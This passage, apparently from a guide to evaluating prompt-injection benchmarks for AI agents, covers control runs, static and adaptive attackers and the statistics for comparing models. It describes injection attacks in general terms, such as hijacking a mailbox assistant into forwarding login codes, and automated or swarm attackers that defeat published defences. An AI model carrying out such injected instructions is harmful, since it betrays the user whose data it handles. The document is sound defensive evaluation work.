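| Harmless text where the injection would be | The same utility as with no injection | The inserted text removes or obscures something the task needs |
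| The attacker's goal as the user's own request | The agent achieves it | The agent lacks the skill or tools, refuses the goal, or succeeds without the check noticing |
| An email with instructions the user wants followed | The agent follows them | The agent never reads the email, or ignores all instructions in emails |
| A script that always obeys the attacker | ASR of 100% | Some attacks can't succeed, or the check misses successes |
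| A script that never obeys the attacker | ASR of 0% and full utility | The harness or the attacker check creates successes, or the utility check rejects completed tasks |
| One change to the system prompt, tool format or injection position | Similar ASR and the same ranking of models | The score depends on that detail |

The scripts are the place to start, because they need no model and cost almost nothing. A script is a fixed list of tool calls that runs in the harness in place of the agent. A script that never obeys the attacker would have exposed ASB's fault at once, because if it picked the two right tools and then ran whatever plan the software returned, it would have called LoanFraud and been scored as hijacked. A script that obeys the attacker and then finishes the user's task is also worth adding, because it would have caught the strict count of Alice's messages. No script would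 have caught AgentDojo's overwritten bill, because the correct payment details are already in its list of calls. That fault appears only when a model has to read the bill, as in the run with harmless text.

Suppose the always-obeying script scores 94% on the mailbox benchmark. Then 18 of the 300 probes can't register a successful attack, and a model that fell for every attack would still look 6% resistant. The team should repair those probes or drop them for every model before it sees any model's results. Otherwise it will be tempted to look for faults only in the cases that surprise it.

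A script can also stand in for a strong attacker when the test targets a defence outside the model. *ceLLMate* (2025) describes a defence that restricts what an agent can do in a web browser. The available fixed attacks rarely worked, so the researchers wrote a script that directly carried out the steps of each attacker goal, as a fully hijacked agent might. The defence blocked all 12 attacks. This is good evidence about the defence's rules for those 12 goals, but it can't show how often an attacker would gain that much control of the agent.

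Runs without an injection can reveal faults in how the benchmark scores the attacker's goal, as well as the user's task. *ANGLER* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of nine simulated websites in which the attacker check must come out negative on the freshly reset site before each run, so that a change left over from earlier doesn't count as an attack. In the mailbox, for example, a message already forwarded to an outside address could be mistaken for a successful attack. The team should apply the check again after the uninjected run, since an agent may do what the attacker wants even without an injection, as Llama may have done in ASB.

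The harmless text, such as a notice about office parking, should match the injection in position and length. The team can also run the attack's wrapper (its formatting and framing) without the attacker's goal. *Render Before Reading* gives a reason to do both. Two of its seven attack texts dictate the form of the reply, and most of Gemini 3.1 Pro's failures on user tasks occurred with those two. Some replies were empty or broke off partway. When the untrusted content reached the model as an image, those failures fell from 51 to 14. Such an attack does damage even if the model never adopts the attacker's goal, and running the wrapper alone would show how much.

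Including a legitimate instruction in an email guards against a different mistake, rewarding an assistant for ignoring its mail. The builder's overdue invoice already does this if the user wants the assistant to act on what the email says. A well-written user task can also confirm that the agent read the relevant text. One task in WASP, a benchmark for web agents, was to post a set comment on a software issue, which the agent could do without reading the description that contained the attack. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) instead has the agent choose between two comments depending on whether the description mentions serious data loss, so the agent has to read the description to choose reliably.

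A test can also fail because the attack text never reaches the model. In one experiment in *Render Before Reading*, the model Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus received untrusted content either as text or as speech. In the text condition, the provider's interface rejected one of the seven attack texts in all 56 of its runs, before it reached the model. The published attack success rate (ASR) of 50.5% includes those runs (198 of 392). Among the 336 runs that reached the model, it would be 59%. The rejections may also explain why utility under attack was lower with text (82.1%) than with speech (93.4%). If the rejected runs all counted as failed tasks, utility among the other text runs was about 96%, slightly higher than with speech. The researchers point out the rejections, and a harness that logs rejected inputs separately from the model's refusals makes them easy to spot.

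### Agents that start an attack and don't finish it

Giving the agent the attacker's goal as the user's own request measures whether it could carry out that goal. This control matters most in long tasks, where an agent can fall for an attack and then fail to finish the task it was given by the attacker. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on working copies of websites. It uses two attack rates, which *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) defines clearly. The intermediate rate counts runs in which the attack diverts the agent at any point, and the end-to-end rate counts runs in which the agent completes the attacker's goal. Attacks partly succeeded in up to 86% of cases, but even the best agents often struggled to complete the attacker's goal. *WASP* calls this "security by incompetence". Such security is unreliable because it disappears as agents become more capable, even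 if they become no easier to fool.

Later readers have sometimes confused partial with complete attack success. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) cites WASP for attack success rates between 16% and 86%, which suggests that some agents completed the attacker's goal in most cases, but the 86% is the rate of partial success.

A low end-to-end rate can come from weak attacks as well as from an incompetent agent. *MUZZLE* (2026), which describes an automated attacker for web agents, compares its attacks with WASP's fixed template on the same goals, with ten runs for each application. Its attacks succeeded end to end 86.7% of the time, and the template succeeded 20% of the time. The agents could evidently complete these goals, so the template's failures must have come largely from weak attack text. The comparison favors the automated attacker, because the researchers chose goals for which they had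 already confirmed a complete attack. It still shows that a team should try a better attack before attributing unfinished attacks to an incompetent agent.

When an attack fails, the defence may not be the reason either. *Prismata* (2026), which proposes a defence for web agents, therefore reports both the ASR and the share of attacks that the defence actively neutralised. Averaged over its main tests, the ASR fell from 85.5% to 0.7%, and the defence neutralised 93.1% of attacks. So roughly 6% of attacks failed without being neutralised, for example because the agent ignored the text. In one WASP setting, the plain attack had succeeded only once without the defence, so blocking it was very little evidence that the defence worked.

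The mailbox team can learn more from its failures by logging how far each attack got. For attacks that plant a button or link, Huang and colleagues record whether the agent clicked it, and separately whether the attacker had achieved the goal at the end. They also record whether the agent caused the harm and later undid it. An email can't be unsent, so a run in which the assistant forwards the login code and then deletes the sent message should still count as a success for the attacker.

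### Correcting for competence

Suppose the mailbox team compares a weak model with a strong one. When the user asks directly, the weak model can carry out the attacker's goal in 40% of the probes and the strong model in 95%. Attacks succeed in 10% of all probes on the weak model and 15% on the strong one. If attacks succeed only where the model can carry out the goal, the figures are as follows.

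| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Probes with an achievable goal | 120 of 300 | 285 of 300 |
| Successful attacks | 30 | 45 |
| ASR over all probes | 10% | 15% |
| ASR over achievable probes | 25% | 16% |

The weak model looks safer over all probes and less safe over the achievable ones, and both comparisons are correct. A company estimating how much harm this week's release would allow should use the ASR over all probes, because an attack does no harm if the model is unable to carry it out. The rate over achievable probes is more useful for predicting what happens after an upgrade. If the weak model's successor could carry out 95% of the goals and was just as easy to divert, its ASR over all probes would be 0.25 × 0.95, or about 24%. The achievable rate is also closer to the success rate of a well-informed attacker, who would choose goals that the assistant can carry out.

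Ability is rarely all or nothing, so the team should make the direct request several times in each scenario. Let c_i be the model's success rate in scenario i when the user asks, and f_i the chance that it adopts the attacker's goal when the request arrives by injection. If the model is equally capable in both situations, its ASR is the average of f_i × c_i. Dividing by the average of c_i gives

Σ f_i c_i / Σ c_i,

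which is an average of the f_i that gives more weight to scenarios the model handles well. No arbitrary cut-off for "achievable" is necessary.

But the weights differ between models. The weak model's 120 achievable probes are probably the easy ones, while the strong model's 285 include many hard ones. Suppose 36 of the 45 successful attacks on the strong model are among the weak model's 120 probes. On those shared probes, the strong model's ASR is 30% against the weak model's 25%, and the ranking reverses again. If only 18 are, the strong model's ASR is 15%, below the weak model's. To compare two models' susceptibility to injection, the team should therefore use the goals that both can carry out, and publish the results for each scenario so that others can do the same.

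The direct request is an imperfect measure of whether an agent can carry out the attacker's goal. It is usually easier than the attack, because the agent starts fresh with one task, whereas a hijacked agent is already in the middle of another. The control then overstates what the agent can do under attack, and the corrected rate understates how susceptible it is. An agent can also fail the direct request by refusing it, so someone has to read the failures. For example, one AgentDojo goal combines booking a hotel with emailing out personal information, and GPT-4o's ASR of zero on it could mean that the model can't complete both halves or that it refuses to. Asking for each half separately, and then for both together, would help distinguish these explanations.

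### One change at a time

A model can also be able and willing to act but wait for the user to clarify the request. Claude Haiku 4.5 put off payments for this reason in the AgentDojo runs of *Render Before Reading*. After a new system prompt told it to act without asking for clarification, the fixed attacks succeeded in two of the 130 scenarios, up from none.

A change of two scenarios is small. A pool of much stronger attacks succeeded against the same model, with the same changed prompt, in nearly all the banking scenarios, so taking the original zero as proof of resistance would have been a serious mistake. Because the stronger attacks also ran with the changed prompt, they can't show how much the habit of deferring would have protected the model.

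Whether deferral counts as resistance depends on what the team wants to know. For a product that ships with the default prompt, an assistant that asks before it pays is safer, provided the user reads the question and says no. But deferral is weak evidence that the model can tell the user's instructions from an attacker's. In the direct-request control, the user asks for a payment with the same details missing. If Haiku hesitates there too, it is reacting to the missing details. If it acts for the user and not for the injected text, it has distinguished between them. The team could also write an attack that supplies every detail, or add a simulated user who answers the assistant's questions. In most benchmarks nobody answers, so the run ends at the question and the attack counts as a failure.

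The researchers changed the prompt only for Haiku. This is fair for their main purpose, comparing text with images on the same model. It is less fair for ranking Haiku against the other nine models, whose prompts lacked the added push to act. A team that wants a ranking should run every model with both prompts.

The tool format needs the same check. Models can call a tool through the provider's built-in interface or write the call out as structured text. *Render Before Reading* accepts either in its DirectInject test. A harness that recognised only the built-in form would record a written-out call as a failed attack, so a model that usually writes its calls out would look resistant. The harness would also miss written-out calls for the user task, so unexpectedly low benign utility is a useful warning. To test the effect of the injection's position, the team can move the same text from the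 start of an email to the end.

For the mailbox assistant, 60 of the 300 probes, chosen to cover every family and goal, are enough for a first look. The team runs them in the standard setup, then changes the prompt, the tool format and the position one at a time, for four runs per probe on each model. If every model's ASR rises by a similar amount, the ranking holds, and the team only has to state which setup it used. If only one model's ASR jumps, the ranking depends on the setup, and the team should publish both results. Changing one thing at a time can miss combined effects, such as a position that matters only when the prompt tells the assistant not to ask questions. Testing every combination of two prompts, two tool formats and two positions takes 8 × 60 = 480 runs per model.

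## Experiments with fixed and adaptive attackers

None of these controls changes the attacker. The mailbox team wrote its 300 attack texts before it ran any model, and every model gets the same emails no matter how it handled the last one. Texts like these are *static attacks*. In an *adaptive attack*, the attacker sends a text, sees what happened, rewrites it and tries again. Real attackers can do this, so the team needs to know how much its score would rise if the attacker adapted.

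Static sets are good for comparing models because every model faces the same probes. The team can look up the exact cases where an attack succeeded against one model and failed against another. A second run of 300 probes costs little and shows how much of the score is due to chance. If the next release of the same model does worse, the team knows that a stronger attacker isn't the cause.

But a static set can't show how well a system would resist an attacker who adapts to it, and it stops being useful even for comparison once its texts stop working. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on several models. On Claude Haiku 4.5, AgentDojo's polite message from the "user" succeeded 0.3% of the time with no defence. The attack success rate was therefore close to zero with every defence, whether or not the defence did anything.

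### Low static scores that did not last

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (*The Attacker Moves Second*, 2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had ASRs near zero in their original evaluations. For each defence, they chose the method they thought most likely to work, such as automated search, reinforcement learning or human attackers. Two of the defences only change the prompt. One marks off part of the text so that the model can tell instructions from data, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted content. Against these two, AgentDojo's static attacks had ASRs as low as 1%, while an adaptive search exceeded 95% on both. Against Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, the ASR rose from 2% with static attacks to 96% with adaptive ones.

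These jumps mix two effects, because an adaptive attacker learns from its failures and also gets many more tries. To separate them, a team can give its static texts the same number of attempts, with no rewriting, and compare the results.

The three-stage test in *Indirect Prompt Injections* gives another reason for caution. Each later stage runs only if the earlier attacks have failed. Stage 1 is an existing AgentDojo attack, and stage 2 uses seven new templates written in advance. Only stage 3 is adaptive. In that stage, a language model that knows about the defence rewrites the attack over ten rounds, using feedback from each. The paper compares its own Sanitizer, which rewrites tool outputs, with PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and remove injections.

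| Cases broken, AgentDojo's Slack tasks | PromptArmor | Sanitizer |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1, existing attack | 8.0% | 0.0% |
| Stage 2, new fixed templates | 64.0% more | 12.5% more |
| Stage 3, adaptive attack | 3.5% more | 17.5% more |
| Cumulative ASR | 75.5% | 30.0% |

Fixed texts caused most of PromptArmor's collapse, so a better static set would have exposed it without any adaptive attacker. By contrast, more than half of the Sanitizer's failures appeared only in stage 3.

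The stage 3 row is also easy to misread. By then PromptArmor had only 28% of its cases left, and the adaptive attacker broke an eighth of those. The Sanitizer had 87.5% left, and the attacker broke a fifth of those. Stage 3 was therefore, if anything, more effective against the Sanitizer, although PromptArmor's remaining cases were presumably the hardest to break. The test covers only the Slack environment, and the people who built the better-scoring defence also wrote the attacks.

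Ma and colleagues wanted an adaptive test that anyone would have the resources to repeat. Their software starts from known attack texts and keeps a ranked list of what it has tried. In each round, a language model takes the list, generates a possible explanation for why some texts did better than others, and writes one new text. The default is six rounds. The only feedback is the number of user tasks the text hijacked, and the model has no access to the defence or the agent's reasoning.

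Even this modest attacker raised ASR against some filters on GPT-4o-mini, an old and fairly weak model. ASR rose from 0% to 28.0% against PIGuard, a classifier that removes suspicious sentences from tool outputs, and from 12.6% to 33.4% against DataFilter, another filter. The new attacks did worse than the static one against a few weak defences, because AutoDojo has to return a text that differs from all its starting texts, even when one of those works better. Defences that limit what the agent can do mostly resisted the new attacks better than filters did. ASR against DRIFT, which checks each action against a plan, rose only from 2.6% to 6.4%, but DRIFT also reduced the agent's benign utility by 18 percentage points.

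AutoDojo leaves out AgentDojo's workspace environment, the one closest to a mailbox, because in about 53% of its cases the agents completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's. An attacker that learns from successes has almost nothing to learn from in that environment. The mailbox team will probably have the same problem with a weak agent, and the direct-request control would reveal it before the search begins.

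### User tasks that leave the action open

Ma and colleagues also sorted AgentDojo's user tasks by how much the user leaves to outside content. Some tasks are fully specified, such as changing an address to one the user gives. In others, the user names the action but leaves the details to a file, such as when paying a bill. In a few, the user leaves the action itself open, such as by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list on a web page. Under the static attack with no defence, GPT-4o-mini's ASR was 43.3% for the fully specified tasks, 63.9% for those with open details and 87.5% for those with an open action.

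PIGuard and similar filters seemed to remove most of this difference, but it reappeared under the adaptive attacks. With PIGuard in place, the ASR was 17.3% on fully specified tasks and 54.2% on open-action ones. If the user has asked the agent to do whatever a document calls for, the attacker can use an entry that reads as ordinary data, which a filter trained to spot orders lets through. Three defences that restrict the agent's actions, including DRIFT, kept the ASR at or below 11% for every type of task.

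The evidence for the pattern is weaker than the percentages suggest, because only four of the 57 user tasks leave the action open. Three of those are in Slack, where attacks succeed unusually often anyway, and none is in travel. On a second benchmark, AgentDyn, which has 12 such tasks, the pattern held in two of three environments. In the third, attacks on undefended GPT-4o-mini succeeded more than 66% of the time whatever the type of task. Its logs show that the agent took much the same steps whatever the user asked, so it encountered the injected text just as often, which may explain the result. Differences in how often the agent encounters the injection may therefore also explain part of the pattern elsewhere. To test this, a team needs several tasks of each kind in the same environment and a record of whether the agent read the injection.

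### How much the score depends on the attacker

None of these studies defends a static score as evidence of security, but they disagree about what should replace it. Nasr and colleagues give the attacker plenty of computing power because they want to know whether a defence can be broken, not how hard it is to break. They argue that even their own tests can't prove a defence secure. On a selected subset of scenarios, their search succeeded 69% of the time, while human attackers between them succeeded every time. Ma and colleagues call this kind of attack a valuable stress test, but object that nobody can reproduce it or run it at scale when people help write the attacks.

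Both positions are right, for different purposes. A tailored attack is the better way to find out whether a defence can be broken at all, but it is a poor way to compare two defences, because the one that broke more often may just have faced a better attack. Nasr and colleagues warn that their attack success rates aren't necessarily comparable across defences.

Adaptive attacks on the same defense can produce very different results. The ASR against PIGuard was 71% in Nasr and colleagues' tests, where the attacker saw the classifier's confidence score. In AutoDojo, where the attacker saw only which attacks succeeded, it was 28.0% with GPT-4o-mini behind the filter and 4.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. More information doesn't always help the attacker, though. When Ma and colleagues revealed the classifier's scores and the reasons for each failure, the ASR with GPT-4o-mini fell from 28.0% to 23.4%,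 largely because the new texts passed the filter but the agent no longer followed them.

The model that writes the attacks can matter even more. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, from June 2026, ran the same search on 80 AgentDojo cases with two attacker models, GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5-mini. When the search wrote a separate text for each case, switching the attacker from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5 raised the ASR against GPT-5 from 2.8% to 4.5%. When the search had to find one text that worked across many tasks, the same switch raised the ASR from 0.4% to 4.7%. Refusals are part of the problem, because an attacker that refuses to write attacks makes the target look safer than it is. With GPT-5-mini as the attacker, about 47% of the search's outcomes were at first empty or a refusal, and about 23% still were after the researchers changed the setup.

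Results also depend on how many attempts the attacker gets. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) tested nine configurations of a chatbot that kept three secrets in its system prompt. Eight of the configurations had some defence. The attacker, here the user, sent ten messages per round and developed the ones that came closest to succeeding. After 25 rounds, no defended configuration had been fully broken. In longer runs of up to 500 rounds, five of them reached a severity of 0.9 out of 1, on a scale where each secret counts for 0.3. They broke at rounds 39, 49, 84, 247 and 277, each time suddenly, after a long stretch with scores near zero. Low scores in early rounds are therefore weak evidence that a defence will last.

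Only the two configurations that filtered the chatbot's output had no leaks. That result is partly built into the test, because the filter blocks replies that contain text from the system prompt and the scoring program detects leaks by looking for the same text. A secret spelled backwards could get past both. Deep and colleagues, several of whom work for a company that sells AI testing, also conclude that every defence relying on the model eventually broke. But in their own results, the combined defences without the output filter never passed a severity of 0.1 in 5,000 attacks, which is too low for even one complete secret to have leaked.

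The same study compared three undefended models by having each attack itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 disclosed everything within ten rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 rounds to reach its peak. Claude may be better at keeping secrets or worse at extracting them, and this design can't separate the two explanations.

Finally, the attacker's preparation can affect the score. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, used 16 cooperating agents that share notes and see one another's best attempts, with up to 320 queries per scenario. Their 100 scenarios have harmless attacker goals, such as logging a blood pressure reading while the user books a tutor, so a model gets no credit for refusing to do harm. The attackers normally start with a fixed collection of strategies that worked on an older Gemini model.

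With Gemini 4 Argon attacking, Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood 150 queries in 34% of scenarios. An attacker that started with no strategies did about as well, leaving 35% unbroken. But when the attacker could add each success to its collection as it went, only 5% remained unbroken. That setting also makes the score depend on the order of the scenarios, because the attacker has more successes to draw on in the later ones.

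### A frozen set and a fixed attacker

The mailbox team can run both kinds of test and report them separately. The first test gives every model the same frozen set of 300 probes. The second runs one automated attacker on the same 50 scenarios. The team fixes the attacker's model version, instructions, starting texts, feedback and number of queries before testing begins, and wipes the attacker's memory between scenarios. Google DeepMind takes a similar approach. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a suite of adaptive attacks that runs against past, current and future Gemini versions, and reports each ASR with the number of queries used.

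An open-weight model is a sensible choice of attacker, since a company can withdraw a hosted model at any time. In Kurakin and colleagues' tests against Gemini 3.6 Flash, the open-weight GLM-5.3 was a stronger attacker than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Ready-made attack tools need checking before use. The only reproducible open-source attacker that Kurakin and colleagues found broke 2 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios, while their own version broke 6 within 25 queries.

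The second part also needs its own threat model. The mailbox attacker in the original threat model can't see the assistant's replies, so it has nothing to adapt to. The new attacker has its own account, where it rehearses emails before sending the best one to the victim. The team should state separate budgets for rehearsal queries and emails to the victim.

For the rehearsal, the team records the query at which each scenario first broke. The result is a curve:

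ASR(k) = scenarios broken at or before query k / all scenarios.

One run at the full budget gives the whole curve. Suppose the attacker gets 100 queries in each of the 50 scenarios, and two models give these results:

| Queries allowed | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 8% |
| 10 | 10% | 12% |
| 50 | 22% | 14% |
| 100 | 30% | 14% |

C is safer against an attacker who gives up after a few tries, and D against one who persists. The curve also shows whether the search was still making progress when the budget ran out, though the sudden breaks in Deep and colleagues' tests show that progress can resume after a flat stretch.

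Kurakin and colleagues' most resistant model, Gemini 4 Argon, was still losing ground at the end. Attacked by another copy of Argon, it resisted in 87% of scenarios at 150 queries and 66% at the full 320, which means that the ASR rose from 13% to 34%. If the attempts had been independent, with no learning, the extra queries could have raised it to about 26% at most. The attacker therefore seems to have improved as it went, although with 100 scenarios chance may explain part of the gap. (The Gemini models ran without the additional defences that surround them in Google's products.)

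A text that worked once in rehearsal may have worked by chance. The June study ran each finished text six times and repeated every search four times. Against GPT-5, its two search methods had almost the same average ASR, 4.5% and 4.7%, but one succeeded at least once on about 14% of the cases and the other on 30%. Shi and colleagues go further and test each text on conversations that were not used in the search and contain different private information. The mailbox team could do the same by running each successful email in several fresh mailboxes, with the user's request worded differently. The success rate in those mailboxes would be a better estimate of how often the email would work on a real victim.

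Someone should also read the runs scored as successes, because a search that rewards every such run will find mistakes in the success check as readily as weaknesses in the model. Nasr and colleagues verified all their attacks by hand for this reason.

The adaptive part takes up to 50 × 100 = 5,000 runs per model, compared with 300 for the frozen set. Searches that succeed early use fewer runs, so the most resistant models take the most runs to test.

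### Whether a ranking survives a different attacker

Using a fixed attacker makes the comparison repeatable, but that attacker may happen to work better against some models than others. We can check for this by changing the attacker and seeing whether the models' ranking stays the same. Kurakin and colleagues' results allow this check for seven models. The table gives the share of scenarios in which each attacker succeeded.

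| Model under attack | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacking, 150 queries | Gemini 3.7 Flash, 150 | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 150 | Gemini 4 Argon, 150 | Gemini 4 Argon, 320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 23% | 27% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 18% | 30% | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 87% | 89% | 97% | 99% |
| Kimi K3 | 91% | 91% | 93% | 95% | 99% |
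| GLM-5.3 | 92% | 93% | 93% | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94% | 93% | 97% | 99% | 99% |

The models' ranking stays mostly the same between the weakest attacker and the strongest, at 150 queries, although the rates change greatly. Of the 21 pairs that the seven models form, 18 keep their order, two reverse (Gemini 3.7 and 3.8 Flash, and Gemini 3.6 Flash and Kimi K3), and one becomes a tie.

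Those reversals are meaningful only if the differences behind them exceed the normal variation between identical runs. The study reports results for Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking Gemini 3.6 Flash in two places, apparently from the same setup. Gemini 3.6 Flash resisted 11% of scenarios in one and 17% in the other. If that gap is ordinary variation between runs, the differences of three to five points between Gemini 3.7 and 3.8 Flash could also be noise, and it would be fair to call those two models tied.

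The table also shows that an attacker can be too weak or too strong to be useful for comparing models. The three Flash attackers never broke Argon, so their results couldn't distinguish it from an even more resistant model. At 320 queries, the strongest attacker broke four models 99% of the time, which hides any differences between them. Reporting the whole curve lets the team compare weak models at small budgets and strong ones at large budgets.

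All four attackers are Gemini models, however, and they share strategies developed on an older Gemini. The three open-weight models still broke more often than the Gemini models in nearly every comparison, even though this setup might be expected to put the Gemini models at a disadvantage. The setup could also make Argon look better relative to Gemini 3.6 Flash, if the older model's weaknesses are more like those of 3.6 Flash. When Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash attacked instead, they broke 3.6 Flash in 85% to 91% of scenarios and Argon in no more than about 3%, so that gap doesn't depend on having a Gemini attacker. But they used the same strategies, which may still explain some of the gap.

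For its own check, the mailbox team should run the first attacker twice against every model to measure the variation between runs. It then needs a second attacker that uses a model from another developer, different starting texts and preferably a different search method. If the gap between two models is clearly larger than the variation between runs, and the same model does better against both attackers, the team can report that this model resisted better. If the order changes with the attacker, the team should publish both curves and not rank the two models.

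The team can also run the emails that worked against each model on all the others, so that the models again face identical probes. Each model's score should leave out the emails developed against it, since those were selected for succeeding there. A low score may not mean that a model is robust, because attacks often fail to transfer between model families. In the June study, attacks optimised on the small Qwen3-4B with a gradient-based method still worked 22% to 36% of the time on larger Qwen models, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A frozen set built entirely on one small open model would therefore make those two look almost immune, even though a search aimed directly at GPT-5 found at least one working attack in 30% of cases.

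## Whether the benchmark separates models: statistical evidence

Suppose the mailbox team runs its frozen set on two models. Of the 300 probes, 30 succeed against Model E and 45 against Model F, so the ASRs are 10% and 15%. E looks more resistant, but a different 300 probes written to the same plan might have narrowed or reversed the gap. A benchmark separates two models if the difference between their scores is larger than chance variation in the choice of probes can explain.

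If the probes are independent, a rate p measured on n of them has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is roughly how far the score tends to fall from the true rate. The standard error is 1.7 percentage points for E and 2.1 for F, so the difference between them has a standard error of √(1.7² + 2.1²) ≈ 2.7 points. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed difference gives a 95% interval of −0.3 to 10.3 points, calculated by a method that captures the true value 95% of the time. Because the interval includes zero, the results are barely compatible with two equally resistant models.

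### Probes that share a scenario

Even this interval is too narrow, because the six probes in each scenario tend to succeed or fail together. Once five have failed, a sixth failure adds little information.

Statisticians measure the loss with the *design effect*. For m probes per scenario, and a correlation of ρ between the results of two probes in the same scenario, it is

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With six probes per cluster and a within-cluster correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 3.5. The 300 probes then provide as much information as about 86 independent ones (300 / 3.5). The standard error grows by a factor of √3.5 ≈ 1.9, and the interval for the difference between E and F widens to about −5 to 15 points.

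A correlation of 0.5 is not an extreme assumption. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, compared naive and correct standard errors on ordinary language-model tests. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the naive one, so the 9,622 questions gave only as much information as about 1,000 independent ones. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of AI coding assistance, had 13 runs for each task and design effects from 2.4 to 12.4. At the highest design effect, 13 runs gave little more information than one. The researchers had planned their sample size as if the runs were independent, so they had to drop that calculation and treat their 36 tasks as the sample.

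Adding scenarios therefore improves a benchmark's precision more than adding probes to existing scenarios. Doubling the probes in each scenario to 12 would raise the mailbox team's effective sample from 86 to only 92, while doubling the number of scenarios would raise it to 171 with the same number of runs.

The team can get a valid interval without estimating ρ by using a cluster bootstrap. The team draws 50 scenarios at random from its own 50, allowing repeats and keeping all six probes of each scenario together, and recalculates the ASR. It repeats this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), an injection benchmark with 90 cases, uses this method. *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (2025) instead draws each combination of scenario and injected message separately. This keeps different models' results on the same combination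 together, but it treats two messages in the same scenario as unrelated, so the intervals may be too narrow.

Ignoring the shared scenarios in the mailbox example makes the standard error 47% too small, and mistakes of this size seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

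The 50 scenarios aren't fully independent either, because they combine 10 user tasks with 5 attacker goals. If a model is more vulnerable when it handles invoices, its ASR rises in all five invoice scenarios. The five goals aren't a problem if the threat model includes exactly those five. But the ten tasks are a sample of everything users might ask, so strictly the team should resample whole tasks when computing the interval, and ten is too few for a reliable one. New user tasks are probably the most useful addition to the benchmark.

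### Comparing two models on the same scenarios

E and F were tested on the same scenarios, but the calculation so far has treated them as if they were tested on different ones. Some scenarios are easier for the attacker whatever the model. Subtracting one model's result from the other's within each scenario removes the effect of that shared difficulty.

Suppose F loses two more probes than E in 10 scenarios, one fewer in 5, and the same number in the other 35, which gives the same 15 extra successes. The standard error now depends only on how much these 50 differences vary. It is 2.1 points, so the interval for the gap is about 0.8 to 9.2 points, which excludes zero. The same totals could also come from weaker evidence. If F lost five more probes than E in each of three scenarios and matched it in the rest, the interval would run from −0.5 to 10.5 points, and even that interval would be unreliable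 because the whole gap would come from three scenarios.

Miller calls pairing a "free" reduction in variance, because results on the same questions tend to be correlated even for unrelated models. If two models' scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference. (Miller's worked example puts the reduction at a third, but his own formula gives a half.)

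With one yes-or-no result per scenario, the team can use the exact McNemar test, which *ASPI* applies to its injection results. The test excludes scenarios in which both models had the same result and gives the probability that coin flips would split the rest at least as unevenly. In the invented adaptive test of Models C and D, the attacker broke C in 15 of 50 scenarios and D in 7. If 6 of those 7 scenarios also broke C, then 9 broke only C and 1 broke only D. Coin flips give a split at least that uneven about 2% of the time, so C is very likely the weaker model. If only 2 of the 7 also broke C, the split would be 13 to 5, and coin flips give one at least that uneven about 10% of the time. The published rates would be 30% and 14% in both cases, which is another reason to release the results for each scenario.

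Comparing many models can also produce false positives. Ten models form 45 pairs, and if all ten were equally resistant, about two pairs would still appear to differ at the usual 5% threshold. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, tests every pair and then corrects for the number of comparisons. One option, Holm's procedure, requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05 / 45 ≈ 0.001, the next below 0.05 / 44, and so on until one fails. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes a single test of whether any of the models differ, which reduces to Miller's paired test when there are only two. It also describes a statistical model with a separate effect for each cluster of related questions, but warns that this assumes the same correlation in every cluster. The mailbox team has reason to doubt that assumption if the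 attack's wording matters much more in some scenarios than in others.

### Repeated runs and sample size

Running the probes again reduces some of the noise but not all of it. Let V_b be the variance in the true success rate from one scenario to the next, and V_w the average variance between runs of the same scenario. With n independent scenarios and K runs of each, Miller's formula for the variance of the score is

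(V_b + V_w / K) / n.

Models A and B from the earlier example both have an ASR of 10%, but all of A's variance is between runs, because attacks are equally likely to succeed in every scenario, while all of B's is between scenarios, because attacks succeed only in the same five each time. With one run per scenario, both scores have a standard error of 4.2 points. Ten runs per scenario reduce A's standard error to 1.3 points but leave B's unchanged, because B's results are the same in every run.

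NIST's *New Report*, which introduces a 2026 publication on evaluation statistics, distinguishes performance on the fixed questions in a benchmark from performance on all similar questions. Whether B's score is uncertain depends on which of these the team wants to measure. B's ASR is exactly 10% on these 50 scenarios, but its ASR on other scenarios the team might have written is uncertain by 4.2 points. NIST notes that two models can differ significantly on the fixed measure but not on the general one. The mailbox team needs the wider interval because it cares about emails that nobody has written yet.

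Most models fall between A and B. Miller calculates that if success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, running each probe twice instead of once cuts the variance by a third, and running it four times cuts it by half. No number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds. Two to four runs per probe are therefore a reasonable default, and beyond that, money is better spent on new scenarios.

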